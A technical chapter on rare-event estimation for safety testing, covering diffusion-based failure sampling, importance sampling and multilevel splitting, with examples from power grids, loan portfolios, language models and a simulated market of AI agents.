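Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, argue that AST and other optimisation methods tend to converge on a single failure mode. They illustrate this with two numbers drawn from a normal distribution, where a failure occurs if the second is at least 3 and the first is either at least 3 or at most −3. The two most likely failures, (3, 3) and (−3, 3), have the same probability, so a search that returns only one of them misses half of the failure probability.

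AST can find more than one failure. Lee and colleagues found several types of collision because they searched from 100 starting positions, and the differential version returns ten runs per start. Testers can also repair the first failure, or exclude it from the definition of failure, and then search again. This works if there are few failure modes and testers can describe each one well enough to exclude it. Varying the starting state helps less in the market, which might open in much the same state every day.

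### Sampling the whole distribution of failures

Delecki and colleagues instead draw many failures, each as often as it would occur among real failures. They sample from

$$p^*(\mathbf{x}) \propto \mathbb{1}\{\rho(f(\mathbf{x})) \le r_{\text{fail}}\}\; p(\mathbf{x}),$$

where $\rho$ is the robustness and $r_{\text{fail}}$ is the level at which the run counts as a failure. In the market with seven trajectories, about 60 of 100 samples would involve the false message about a shortage, so a developer would know to repair that weakness before agent 12's misread price.

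To draw such samples, Delecki and colleagues train a *diffusion model*, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. It learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps, and here the data are sequences of disturbances. Because failures are too rare to train on directly, the method approaches them in stages:

1. Draw 10,000 disturbance sequences from the disturbance model, simulate them and calculate the robustness of each.
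2. Set a threshold so that half of the runs are at or below it, and train the diffusion model on the sequences, together with their robustness.
3. Ask the model for new sequences with robustness values between the threshold and failure, and simulate them.
4. Lower the threshold according to the new results, train again on all the runs below the old threshold, and repeat until the threshold reaches the failure level.

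Delecki and colleagues tested the diffusion method on five problems with between two and 1,200 disturbance variables. The largest involved a system that stops an F-16 fighter from flying into the ground, with errors in six sensor readings at each of 200 steps. They compared the method's samples with failures found by plain Monte Carlo. For a simulated lunar lander that fails about once in two million runs, collecting the Monte Carlo failures took two billion runs and 520 days of computing time, while the diffusion method was limited to 100,000 runs. They report that the diffusion method matched the Monte Carlo failures better than AST and the cross-entropy method, and found more varied failures.

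These samplers can also miss failure modes. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares generated failures with failures found by plain Monte Carlo. It reports a coverage of 0.80, which roughly means that 80% of the true failures had a generated failure nearby. The diffusion model's samples also matched the regions where true failures are common better than the cross-entropy method's samples did, scoring 0.89 compared with 0.64. The diffusion model missed some very rare runs in which vehicles moved sideways in unusual ways. According to the paper, a model that covers more kinds of failure also produces more runs that don't fail.

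The problem was worse when one model had to cover several situations. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) first trained a single model on four scenarios at a crossroads. The data were unbalanced, and the model missed failures that involved cars from some of the roads, so the paper used a separate model for each scenario. Testers could do the same for the market only if they already knew how to divide it into scenarios. They would also have to adapt the method to disturbances such as lost orders and false messages, because the disturbances in these experiments were numbers.

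Sampling from $p^*$ also doesn't give the failure probability. The samples show that agent 12's misread price causes 40% of the market's failures, but they would look the same if every failure were a thousand times rarer.

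## Importance sampling and the probability of failure

*Importance sampling* estimates how often a system fails by drawing runs from an altered distribution $q$, the *proposal distribution*, in which failure is common. To correct for the change, each run gets a weight,

$$w(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q(\mathbf{x})},$$

which is small if the proposal makes the run more likely than it really is. The estimate from $N$ runs is the average weight, with safe runs counted as zero:

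$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(\mathbf{x}_i)\,\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}_i) \in F\}.$$

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is correct, because $q$ cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[w(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \in F\}\big] = \sum_{\mathbf{x}} q(\mathbf{x})\,\frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q(\mathbf{x})}\,\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \in F\}$$
$$= \sum_{\mathbf{x}} p(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \in F\} = P_{\text{fail}}.$$

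The proof requires only that the proposal can produce every failing run that could really happen.

In the market with seven possible trajectories, a proposal might draw each of the five failing ones in 10% of runs. Trajectory C, in which agent 12 misreads a price, has a true probability of 0.0004, so its weight is 0.004. The three trajectories with false messages have weights of 0.002 each, and the one in which a hostile instruction reaches every agent has a weight of 0.00001. On average, the estimate is $0.1 \cdot (0.004 + 3 \cdot 0.002 + 0.00001) = 0.001001$, which is the correct failure probability. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 180 runs, compared with about 100,000 for plain sampling.

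### The ideal proposal

The best possible proposal is the true distribution restricted to failures, the one that Delecki and colleagues' diffusion model approximates:

$$q^*(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{p(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \in F\}}{P_{\text{fail}}}.$$

The ideal proposal distribution is the original distribution of runs conditioned on failure. Every run drawn from it fails and has a weight of exactly $P_{\text{fail}}$, so a single run would give the answer. But calculating that weight requires $P_{\text{fail}}$, the number testers are trying to estimate.

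Testers can still use the ideal proposal to judge others. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts. If a share $r$ of the proposal's runs fail, then

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\hat{P}_{\text{fail}})}{P_{\text{fail}}^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right],$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the proposal's mix of failures differs from the real mix, and is zero if they match. In the example above, half of the runs fail, so the first term is 1. The proposal draws all five failures equally often although their true probabilities differ, which adds 0.79. A good proposal therefore has to make failures common while keeping them in roughly their real proportions.

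### Learning a proposal

The *cross-entropy method*, a baseline in Moss and colleagues' flight-plan tests, looks for the ideal proposal's closest match within a family that testers can sample from. The family might have one adjustable fault rate per agent, for example. Writing $q_\theta$ for the member with settings $\theta$, the method maximises

$$\sum_{\mathbf{x}} q^*(\mathbf{x}) \log q_\theta(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{P_{\text{fail}}} \sum_{\mathbf{x}} p(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \in F\} \log q_\theta(\mathbf{x}).$$

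The unknown $P_{\text{fail}}$ only scales the whole expression, so the best settings don't depend on it. Like Delecki and colleagues' method, the cross-entropy method approaches failures gradually, in rounds:

1. Draw 1,000 runs from the current proposal, which is the disturbance model itself in the first round.
2. Score the runs and keep the 100 that came closest to failure, known as the *elite*.
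3. Weight each elite run by $p/q$, and set each agent's new fault rate to the weighted share of elite runs in which that agent had a fault.
4. Repeat until at least 100 of the 1,000 runs fail, and fit the rates once more to those failures.
5. Draw fresh runs from the final proposal and calculate the importance sampling estimate.

In the first round, all the weights are 1. If agent 12 had a fault in 30 of the 100 elite runs, its fault rate would rise from 1% to 30%. An agent whose faults don't affect the outcome has a 37% chance of having no faults in those 100 runs, and the formula would then set its rate to zero. The final proposal could never draw a run in which this agent has a fault, so the estimate might be too low. Testers can prevent this by never letting a rate fall below its original value.

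### What many agents do to the weights

Raising the probability of some disturbances in the proposal is known as *tilting*. If each agent's faults are independent, the weight of a run is a product with one factor per agent. Suppose testers raise each agent's fault probability from 0.01 to 0.02. A faulty agent then contributes a factor of 0.5 and a healthy one a factor of 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01. The mean squared factor is

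$$0.02 \cdot \left(\frac{0.01}{0.02}\right)^2 + 0.98 \cdot \left(\frac{0.99}{0.98}\right)^2 \approx 1.0051,$$

so the mean squared weight for $n$ agents is $1.0051^n$.

The *effective sample size* shows how much this matters. It is the number of equally weighted runs that would be about as informative:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The average weight over all the proposal's runs is 1, so for large samples this is roughly $N$ divided by the mean squared weight. The mean squared weight is about 1.7 with 100 agents, so 100 runs are worth about 60. It is about 162 with 1,000 agents, so 162 runs are worth roughly one. The number of separate random draws matters more than the number of agents. If 100 agents each face a new chance of a fault at each of 50 steps, the weight has 5,000 factors and its mean square is about $10^{11}$.

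With 1,000 agents, a typical run from the proposal has 20 faults and a weight of about 0.02. A run with 10 faults, the average in real operation, has a weight of about 23. Only about one in a hundred of the proposal's runs has 10 faults or fewer, but these runs contribute most of the average.

However, this calculation covers all runs, and safe runs don't contribute to the failure estimate. Suppose the system fails when at least 30 of the 1,000 agents have a fault. Every failing run then has a weight below 0.00002, and about 7,000 runs give an error of 10%, while plain sampling needs nearly 500 million. Tilting every agent works here because each agent's fault counts equally towards the failure.

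It works badly if the failure depends on only a few agents. Suppose the system fails when agents 1, 2 and 3 all have a fault, which happens in one run out of a million.

| Proposal | Runs needed for an error of 10% |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 100 million |
| All 1,000 agents raised to 0.02 | 2 billion |
| Only agents 1, 2 and 3 raised to 0.02 | 12.5 million |
| Only agents 1, 2 and 3 raised to 0.5 | 700 |

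Tilting all the agents is 20 times worse than not tilting at all, because tilting the other 997 adds noise to the weights without making failure any more likely.

### Tilting less

Testers should therefore change as few probabilities as they can. A common-cause failure, such as a provider outage that stops every agent, is a single random draw, so testers need to change only one probability. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.1 keeps the effective sample size at about 90% of the number of runs, however many agents there are.

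If testers don't know which agents matter, they can use a mixture of proposals, which picks one of several tilts at random for each run. Blanchet, Li and Nakayama (2018), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Distribution Networks*, apply this to networks such as power grids, where each node has a fixed supply and a random demand. Nodes pass their excess demand to their neighbours, and the network fails if the total excess is too high. This can only happen if at least one node's demand exceeds its supply. Their proposal therefore picks one node, with a probability proportional to its chance of overload, and forces it to overload. The rest of the demands come from the true distribution, given that overload. The weight of a failing run is

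$$w = \frac{\text{sum of all nodes' overload probabilities}}{\text{number of nodes overloaded in this run}},$$

which can never exceed the sum in the numerator.

Blanchet and colleagues tested networks of 3, 10 and 30 nodes with 100,000 runs for each setting. They compared methods by the squared relative error times the computing time. On the 30-node network, the mixture was about 25 times as efficient as plain sampling when the failure probability was about $10^{-5}$. At about $4 \cdot 10^{-7}$, plain sampling found no failures, and the mixture was 13 times less efficient than at $10^{-5}$, probably because one forced overload brought the network down less often. At a failure probability of 3%, the mixture was less efficient than plain sampling.

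In a market of 1,000 agents with a fault probability of 0.01 each, the sum in the numerator would be 10, so the bound is of little use. Forcing one fault gains nothing when about ten agents would have one anyway. The method suits triggers that are rare across the whole population.

Testers can also tilt step by step, choosing each tilt according to what has happened so far in the run. This is *sequential importance sampling*, and Guo, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems*, applied it to blackouts. Their simulator works in stages. At each stage, every line or other component has a probability of failing that depends on the current state of the grid, and the cascade ends when nothing new fails. Guo and colleagues multiplied these probabilities by a constant $\eta$, up to a cap, and updated the weight after every stage:

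$$w = \prod_{j} \left[\;\prod_{k \text{ fails at } j} \frac{p_{j,k}}{q_{j,k}} \prod_{k \text{ survives } j} \frac{1-p_{j,k}}{1-q_{j,k}}\right].$$

Here $p_{j,k}$ is the true probability that component $k$ fails at stage $j$, and $q_{j,k}$ is the raised probability. Guo and colleagues argue that outage probabilities are so small that the factors for surviving components are close to 1. A large blackout with $m$ outages then gets a weight of about $\eta^{-m}$, well below 1. This approximation fails when many components have larger failure probabilities. For the 1,000 agents above, the healthy agents' factors multiply to about 20,000 in a typical run.

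They first tested a standard grid with 300 buses, the points where lines meet, and a total load of 24,000 megawatts. For losses of up to 1,000 megawatts, 2,000 tilted runs with $\eta$ at 1.5 gave nearly the same probabilities as 50,000 plain runs. The plain runs contained no larger losses, while the tilted runs reached 1,400 megawatts, with an estimated probability near $10^{-8}$. Raising $\eta$ to 2 produced losses of over 2,000 megawatts but made the estimates for losses below 600 megawatts less precise.

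They also simulated a provincial grid in China with 1,122 buses. With 2,000 runs for each method, tilting reduced the variance of the estimated probability of losses above 3,000 megawatts by a factor of 20. For losses above 1,000 megawatts, tilting gave a higher variance than plain sampling, $7.8 \cdot 10^{-7}$ compared with $5.6 \cdot 10^{-7}$. Plain sampling found no losses of 4,000 megawatts or more.

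The smallest of these probabilities are hard to trust. With $\eta$ at 2, Guo and colleagues estimate the probability of the largest losses at about $10^{-16}$. With 2,000 runs, that estimate means the weights of the runs with those losses add up to about $2 \cdot 10^{-13}$. If the same losses can also happen in a more likely way that none of the runs took, the true probability might be many times higher, and plain sampling can't check the estimate.

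### A low estimate that looks precise

In the market with seven trajectories, suppose a proposal has learned to produce false messages about shortages. It draws D, E and F in 20% of runs each, but draws C, agent 12's misread price, once in a million runs. In 1,000 runs, about 600 fail through a false message, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimate is about 0.0006, with a standard error under 3% of that value, but the true failure probability is 0.001.

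The mistake is not visible in the data. The failing runs all have equal weights, so their effective sample size is as high as it can be. Nearly every such experiment gives too low an estimate, but the estimator is still unbiased. C would appear in about one in every 1,000 experiments, and its weight of 400 would then raise the estimate to about 0.4, which makes the average over all experiments correct.

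Yang and colleagues warn that effective sample size can't show whether a proposal covers failures it hasn't yet produced. Testers can lower the risk by drawing some runs from the original disturbance model. If 100 of 1,000 runs come from it, no weight can exceed 10, which limits how much an unexpected failure can distort the estimate. But those 100 runs would still miss C about 96% of the time. It also helps to train several proposals from different starting points and see whether they agree, or to estimate the probability of a milder failure with both importance sampling and plain sampling and compare the results. Neither check would necessarily reveal a failure that every proposal misses.

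### Rare outputs of language models

Recent work applies importance sampling to single language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) examines how often a random input makes a model choose a particular next token. The study used small models with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish tokens. The models always picked their most likely token, so the only randomness came from the inputs.

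The target tokens had probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, according to reference values from about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could make only 65,536 model calls. One form of importance sampling tilted the distribution at each input position separately. Another took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could find combinations of tokens that matter together. Both did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activations, and all of these methods beat plain sampling. However, a token with probability $10^{-9}$ would appear only about four times in the reference sample, so its reference value is uncertain by about half.

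Wu and Hilton's measure of error is undefined when an estimate is zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that fitting this formula requires the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice. They also found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it never found an input that produced them. Their measure of error stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

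The ranking of methods depended on how overestimates and underestimates were weighted. When they were weighted about equally, a new splitting-based method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models. When underestimates were penalized far more, an extrapolation method could do best because it tends to overestimate. An estimator for a safety audit might therefore be designed to overestimate, but one used to divide up limited testing time probably should not be.

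Models in use usually choose their words at random, so a fixed prompt can also lead to a rare output. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, studied a small model trained on children's stories and asked how often it writes text that is very hard to read. They tilt the probability of a whole text $\mathbf{y}$ by a score $\phi$, such as a readability index:

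$$p_\lambda(\mathbf{y}) \propto e^{-\lambda \phi(\mathbf{y})}\, p(\mathbf{y}).$$

To sample from this distribution, the algorithm cuts the current text at a random point, uses the model to generate a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. It combines samples from several values of $\lambda$ into a mixture and estimates the missing scale factors from the samples.

Yang and colleagues tested this method on GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, by estimating how often a given token appears in ten tokens of output. For a token with a probability of $6.2 \cdot 10^{-4}$, the estimate was $6.0 \cdot 10^{-4}$. For three tokens with probabilities below $10^{-5}$, the method never produced the token, so its estimate was zero. Yang and colleagues warn that the method's convergence check can pass even when it finds no failures. The comparison may be somewhat unfavourable to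 the method, because they developed a competing one and did not tune Dorman and colleagues' settings for each token.

Iterative Unalignment trains a copy of the model to serve as the proposal distribution. Training raises a signal related to the rare event, such as the probability of the target token at every position. A penalty limits how far the copy's next-token probabilities move from the original's, and the method strengthens the penalty whenever the effective sample size falls below a target. The signal doesn't have to define the event exactly, but it should cover all the ways the event can happen, because the penalty can't recover failures that the signal leaves out.

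The experiments cover 319 events, with probabilities as low as about $10^{-9}$, on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion parameters). Most events were a given token appearing in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. These were convenient because the model's next-token probabilities gave precise reference values without waiting for the token to appear.

For GPT-2 events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, estimates from 128 samples after training had a 95th-percentile error of 1.17 orders of magnitude on average, so about 95% fell within a factor of 15 of the true value. For events between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the compute used for training. For fairly common events, training made it far less efficient than plain sampling.

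The method did less well on events with several parts. It needed up to 2,090 times fewer samples than plain sampling when three given tokens had to appear in a fixed order, but at most 196 times fewer when they could appear in any order, because the proposal then had to cover every order.

Yang and colleagues also tried the cross-entropy method. The weighted version barely made the rare tokens more common. An unweighted version that trained on the best texts concentrated too heavily on them and severely underestimated the probabilities. Another unweighted version, which adjusted only a few of the model's internal values, worked at some accuracy levels for 10-token outputs but gave no measurable gain for rare tokens in 50-token outputs.

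### From one model to a population

In these studies, one model produces one output, and a program can check that output for the event. In the market, the rare event may be that 60 agents order early within a few steps, although each order is normal on its own. Testers can't calculate how often this happens by multiplying 60 individual probabilities, because the agents read each other's messages.

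The probability of a rare output from one agent doesn't determine the probability that the market fails either. If an agent gives a dangerous reply once in a billion calls, a run with 5,000 calls has about a five-in-a-million chance of containing at least one. The market's chance of failing may be much lower if the other agents ignore the reply, or much higher if ordinary replies can also start a cascade.

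One run of the market is also far longer, at about half a million words, than Yang and colleagues' longest outputs, which have 50 tokens. If tilting the models' replies raised the mean squared weight by only 0.1% per token, the mean would be about 1.05 after 50 tokens and about $10^{217}$ after 500,000.

Testers can avoid most of this by tilting only the disturbances. The agents' replies then come from the original models, so their probabilities appear in both $p$ and $q$ and cancel. The weight depends only on the probabilities of the faults and messages that the testers control, so they can calculate it even if the provider doesn't reveal the models' token probabilities. A proposal that sends false messages to three agents and changes nothing else in the market keeps the weights manageable. However, failures that start from the agents' own random choices would be no easier to find than with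 plain sampling.

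## Multilevel splitting and rare cascades

*Multilevel splitting* can also find failures that start from the agents' own random choices, and it leaves every probability in the simulation unchanged. It saves the runs that have come closest to failure, copies them, and continues each copy with new random numbers.

### A product of likelier steps

Suppose the market fails when the price of a good rises from 10 to 30. Every failing run has to reach 15, 20 and 25 first, so

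$$P(30) = P(15)\cdot P(20 \mid 15)\cdot P(25 \mid 20)\cdot P(30 \mid 25),$$

where $P(20 \mid 15)$ is the probability that a run which has reached 15 goes on to reach 20. (A price that jumps straight from 12 to 31 passes all four levels at once.) Each factor can be far larger than the product, so it takes far fewer runs to estimate. In general, testers choose a score function and a series of rising levels, the last of which is failure.

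*Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time* (Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock, 2021) traces multilevel splitting to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris on particles that pass through nuclear shielding. Researchers have since rediscovered it many times, for example to estimate how often telecommunications networks lose packets.

The *fixed-effort* version keeps the number of runs constant:

1. Start 1,000 runs and follow each until it reaches the first level or ends.
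2. Record the share that reached the level, save the state of each of those runs at that moment, and drop the rest.
3. Draw 1,000 states at random from the saved ones, with repeats, and continue each with new random numbers until it reaches the next level or ends.
4. Repeat up to the last level and multiply the shares.

An older version makes a fixed number of copies of each surviving run instead. If testers start with 1,000 runs and expect a tenth to survive each level, they make ten copies of each survivor to keep the population steady. If a fifth survive, the population doubles at every level and reaches 32,000 after five levels. If only a twentieth survive, it shrinks to about 31.

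Take a failure with a probability of $10^{-6}$, divided into six levels with a conditional probability of 0.1 each, and 1,000 runs per level. The squared relative errors of the factors roughly add up, so the relative error of the product is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{6}\frac{1-p_i}{n\,p_i}} = \sqrt{\frac{6 \cdot 0.9}{1{,}000 \cdot 0.1}} \approx 23\%.$$

This takes 6,000 partial runs, while plain Monte Carlo needs about 18 million complete runs for the same error. At five dollars per complete run of the market, the partial runs cost at most $30,000 and plain Monte Carlo costs about $90 million.

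The number of levels matters less than one might expect, as long as there are enough. The table shows different ways of dividing the same 6,000 partial runs.

| Levels | Probability of each step | Runs per level | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 6,000 | 1,290% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 2,000 | 39% |
| 6 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 23% |
| 12 | 0.32 | 500 | 23% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 300 | 26% |

These figures are a best case because they assume that the steps are equally likely, which minimises the variance for a given number of levels, as Bréhier (2015) notes in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*. If one of the six steps had a probability of 0.001 and the other five 0.25 each, the product would be nearly the same, but the relative error would be about 100%.

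They also assume that the runs at each level are independent draws from all the runs that could have reached it, but copies of the same run share its history. Even if every copy had the same chance of advancing, the 100 or so runs that reached the sixth level would descend from only about 27 of the original 1,000. A developer who wanted varied failures would get fewer than the count suggests.

### Letting the runs set the levels

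Testers rarely know beforehand which levels make each step equally likely, so *adaptive multilevel splitting* finds them during the search. It simulates $n$ runs to the end and records each run's highest score. It removes the run with the lowest of these scores, picks a survivor at random, and copies it up to the moment it first exceeded the removed run's score. The copy then continues with new random numbers. The algorithm repeats this replacement until every run has passed the failure level, multiplying its probability estimate by $1 - 1/n$ at each removal.

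Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms in an Idealized Case*, calculate what this costs if the algorithm can draw exactly from the runs above any level and no two runs ever have the same score. Apart from the cost of sorting the runs, a relative error of $\varepsilon$ takes about

$$\frac{(\ln p)^2 - \ln p}{\varepsilon^2}$$

partial runs. For $p = 10^{-6}$ and an error of 23%, that is about 3,900. The cost grows only with the square of the logarithm of $p$, so a failure a thousand times rarer would take a little over twice as many.

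The algorithm has to remove all runs tied for the lowest score together. In the market, if each of 100 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of halting, about 905 of 1,000 runs end with no halted agents and share the lowest score. Removing all 905 together multiplies the estimate by 0.095. Removing them one at a time, and multiplying by 0.999 each time, would give a factor of 0.40, which is more than four times too high.

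Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2018) prove in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* that the estimate is unbiased for any score function and any number of runs, provided the program handles ties and copying correctly and the simulator is a Markov chain. The saved state must therefore contain everything that affects what happens next. For example, the guarantee no longer holds if the tester forgets to copy an agent's notes.

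Hodgson and colleagues point out that simulating a continuous-time process in small steps adds another source of bias, because the simulator can miss a crossing between two steps. The market moves in steps by definition, so this bias doesn't arise.

Because the estimates are unbiased, testers can also run 50 small experiments in parallel on different computers, average the results and use their spread to measure the error.

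### Blackouts and loan defaults

Cascades suit splitting because they usually grow in stages, and the number of failed components is an obvious score. Kim, Bucklew and Dobson (2013), in *Splitting Method for Speedy Simulation of Cascading Blackouts*, used splitting to estimate how likely blackouts of different sizes are. At each stage, their algorithm resamples from the simulated cascades that got that far, and it quickly reached large blackouts that were otherwise out of reach. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Splitting Simulation for Blackout Analysis*, tested splitting on a standard 118-bus grid. It greatly improved efficiency and identified the links whose failure is most likely to lead to a blackout.

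A simple model shows why counting failures can work. In Sloothaak, Borst and Zwart (2018), *The impact of a network split on cascading failure processes*, each of $n$ power lines has a random amount of spare capacity, between 0 and 1. An initial disturbance adds a load of $\theta/n$ to every line. Each line that fails then adds $1/n$ to all the survivors, which may make more of them fail. For large cascades, the probability of at least $k$ failures is approximately

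$$\frac{2\theta}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{n-k}{n}}\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

While $k$ is small compared with $n$, the probability that a cascade reaches $k$ failed lines falls to a tenth when $k$ grows a hundredfold. With levels at 100, 200, 400 and 800 failed lines, a cascade that reached one level would have a probability of about 0.7 of reaching the next, so testers can place the levels wherever they like.

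However, the simulator draws all the spare capacities at the start. If testers copied a half-finished cascade with those capacities, every copy would repeat the original exactly. They have to redraw the spare capacities of the lines that haven't failed. A line that has survived an added load of 0.2 must have a spare capacity between 0.2 and 1, so each copy can draw a new value from that range. The same problem would arise in a market where the only random event was a false message at step 1 and the agents' replies were deterministic.

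Banks face a similar problem when many borrowers default together. Carmona, Fouque and Vestal (2009), in *Interacting particle systems for the computation of rare credit portfolio losses*, simulate many copies of a large loan portfolio. Their method alternates between selection, which favours copies that have moved towards large losses, and mutation, which evolves every copy at random under the original model. It requires only the ability to simulate the background Markov chain. Vestal, Carmona and Fouque, in *Interacting Particle Systems for the Computation of CDO Tranche Spreads*, tested such a method on a toy model with a computable exact solution and found that it estimated small probabilities accurately without a proposal distribution.

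### When the score misleads

Splitting does not help with a step that is itself rare. Suppose that at most five agents panic in nearly every run of the market, but once eight panic, all 100 do. Levels at 10, 30 and 60 agents do not help, because a run that reaches 10 reaches them all. If a run that has reached five has a 0.0001 probability of reaching eight, there is a 90% chance that none of 1,000 copies will do so, and the estimate is then zero. If one copy does reach eight, the estimate is about ten times too high. As with a poor proposal in importance sampling, the estimate is unbiased but usually too low.

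A poor score can also lead testers to copy the wrong runs. Suppose they score each run by the number of agents that have ordered early. In one run out of 100, a supplier's holiday sale leads 60 agents to order early, and nothing bad follows. In one run out of 10,000, a panic leads 60 agents to order early, and prices triple. At a level of 40 early orders, the harmless runs outnumber the dangerous ones by 100 to one, so nearly all the copies come from holiday-sale runs. Most experiments with 1,000 runs would contain no panic to copy.

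The timing of a failure matters as well. Suppose the market fails only if the price is above 30 when the run ends, and testers use the current price as the score. Every run may pass 30 and fall back before the end, and the algorithm then estimates the failure's probability as zero even though it can happen. Bréhier and Lelièvre (2018) describe this problem in *On a New Class of Score Functions to Estimate Tail Probabilities* and propose scores that depend on time. A price of 35 then scores higher at step 49 than at step 20, when it still has time to fall, and only runs that end in failure reach the maximum score.

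The estimate is unbiased for every valid score, so testers can repeat the estimation with a different score and see whether the confidence intervals overlap. Bréhier and colleagues warn that with too few repetitions the intervals may not overlap even though both methods are correct, which can look like bias. If the intervals don't overlap, at least one score needs more runs. Overlap is reassuring, but two scores that miss the same kind of failure would also give overlapping intervals.

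### What a better score would measure

The best possible score is the *committor*, the probability that a run in its current state will go on to fail. Like the ideal proposal in importance sampling, it is impractical because anyone who knew it would already know the failure probability. But a score only has to rank states roughly by how likely they are to lead to failure. In the market, a good score would rise before prices do.

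*Load* is the most direct candidate. Two power grids with 50 failed lines each are in very different positions if the surviving lines run at 95% of capacity in one and 60% in the other. In the market, the equivalent is the volume of open orders relative to the suppliers' stock.

*Exposure* measures how many agents a disturbance can still affect. If 60 agents have read a rumour about a shortage but none has acted on it, the price feed looks normal. The market is still much closer to a panic than if only three agents had read the rumour.

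*Agreement* measures how many agents are about to do the same thing. In Fu and colleagues' bank-run game, depositors report their probability of withdrawing, and the average could serve as a score before anyone withdraws. In the market, testers could save the state, ask each agent on a copy what it would do next, and then discard the copy so that the question can't influence the run. Asking all 100 agents once every ten steps would add about 10% to the number of model calls.

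None of these three measures works for every failure. For example, an outage at a shared model provider would stop all the agents without first raising any of them.

### Learning the score from examples

Testers who can't write a score by hand may be able to learn one. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) start with labelled examples of failures and normal cases. A neural network turns each example into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it, and a formula scores any new case by how close its embedding is to those of the failures.

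Their estimator is a form of *subset simulation*, which structural engineers use when the randomness lies in the inputs and there is no unfinished run to copy. It draws a sample of inputs and sets the first level at the score that only a tenth of them exceed. It then makes small random changes to the inputs above that level, rejecting any change that would take them below it, until it has a full sample again. It repeats these steps until the level reaches the failure threshold. The estimated failure probability is the product of the shares of each sample that exceeded the next level.

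If the high-scoring region doesn't match the real failures exactly, the estimator corrects for the difference:

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{region}) \cdot \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

Precision is the share of the region that consists of failures, and recall is the share of failures that lie in the region. With a region probability of 0.00002, a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, the corrected estimate is 0.00003.

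Wang and colleagues first estimated how often small random changes to images of handwritten digits make a classifier misread them. On 100 images, plain Monte Carlo with a million changes per image gave an average probability of 0.00403. Their five best scores gave between 0.00402 and 0.00403, while an established version of subset simulation gave 0.00964. The average error per image was about 400 to 500 times smaller with these scores than with subset simulation. However, plain sampling can easily estimate a probability of 0.4%, so this test provides little evidence about rare failures.

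Wang and colleagues then estimated the probability of unsafe answers from a language model. Their estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, which they interpreted as agreement within the references' 27.9% uncertainty. They made the failures rare by multiplying the measured rate by an assumed share of hostile users. When they switched to a different kind of hostile input and kept the old correction factor, the error was about 42%. Measuring the factor again reduced the error to 2.93%.

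The method guarantees, with a probability of at least 95%, that the estimate is less than 20 times the probability it targets, even if testers stop early. It has no matching guarantee against underestimates, which are more dangerous in a safety test. For the market, testers would also need labelled examples of failed markets to learn a score, and a way to turn the state of 100 agents into an embedding.

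### Copying unfinished texts

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, have a single model start many answers to the same prompt and pause them at fixed points in the text. At each pause, they group the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in failure and give every group about the same number of copies. Each copy carries a weight, and the copying leaves each group's total weight unchanged.

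Suppose 1,000 unfinished stories each have a weight of 0.001, and 990 of them are cheerful and ten are sinister. After the pause, there are 500 copies in each group. Each group keeps its total weight, so a cheerful copy has a weight of 0.00198 and a sinister one 0.00002. A cheerful story may still turn sinister later, so the method thins out that group without dropping it. The estimate is the total weight of the stories that end in failure. Liu and colleagues prove that it is unbiased no matter how the stories are grouped.

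They tested the method on a small model trained on children's stories and estimated how often it continues a given opening with a toxic text. More than a million plain samples gave a reference probability of $1.24 \cdot 10^{-5}$. Those samples included 13 toxic stories, so the reference is uncertain by about 28%. Every other method had a budget of 14,336 samples.

| How the method groups unfinished stories | Average estimate | Experiments that returned zero | Efficiency compared with plain sampling |
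|---|---|---|---|
| By the model's internal activations, later by toxicity score | $1.29 \cdot 10^{-5}$ | 2.9% | 2.16 times |
| By toxicity score throughout | $1.86 \cdot 10^{-5}$ | 5.9% | 0.38 times |
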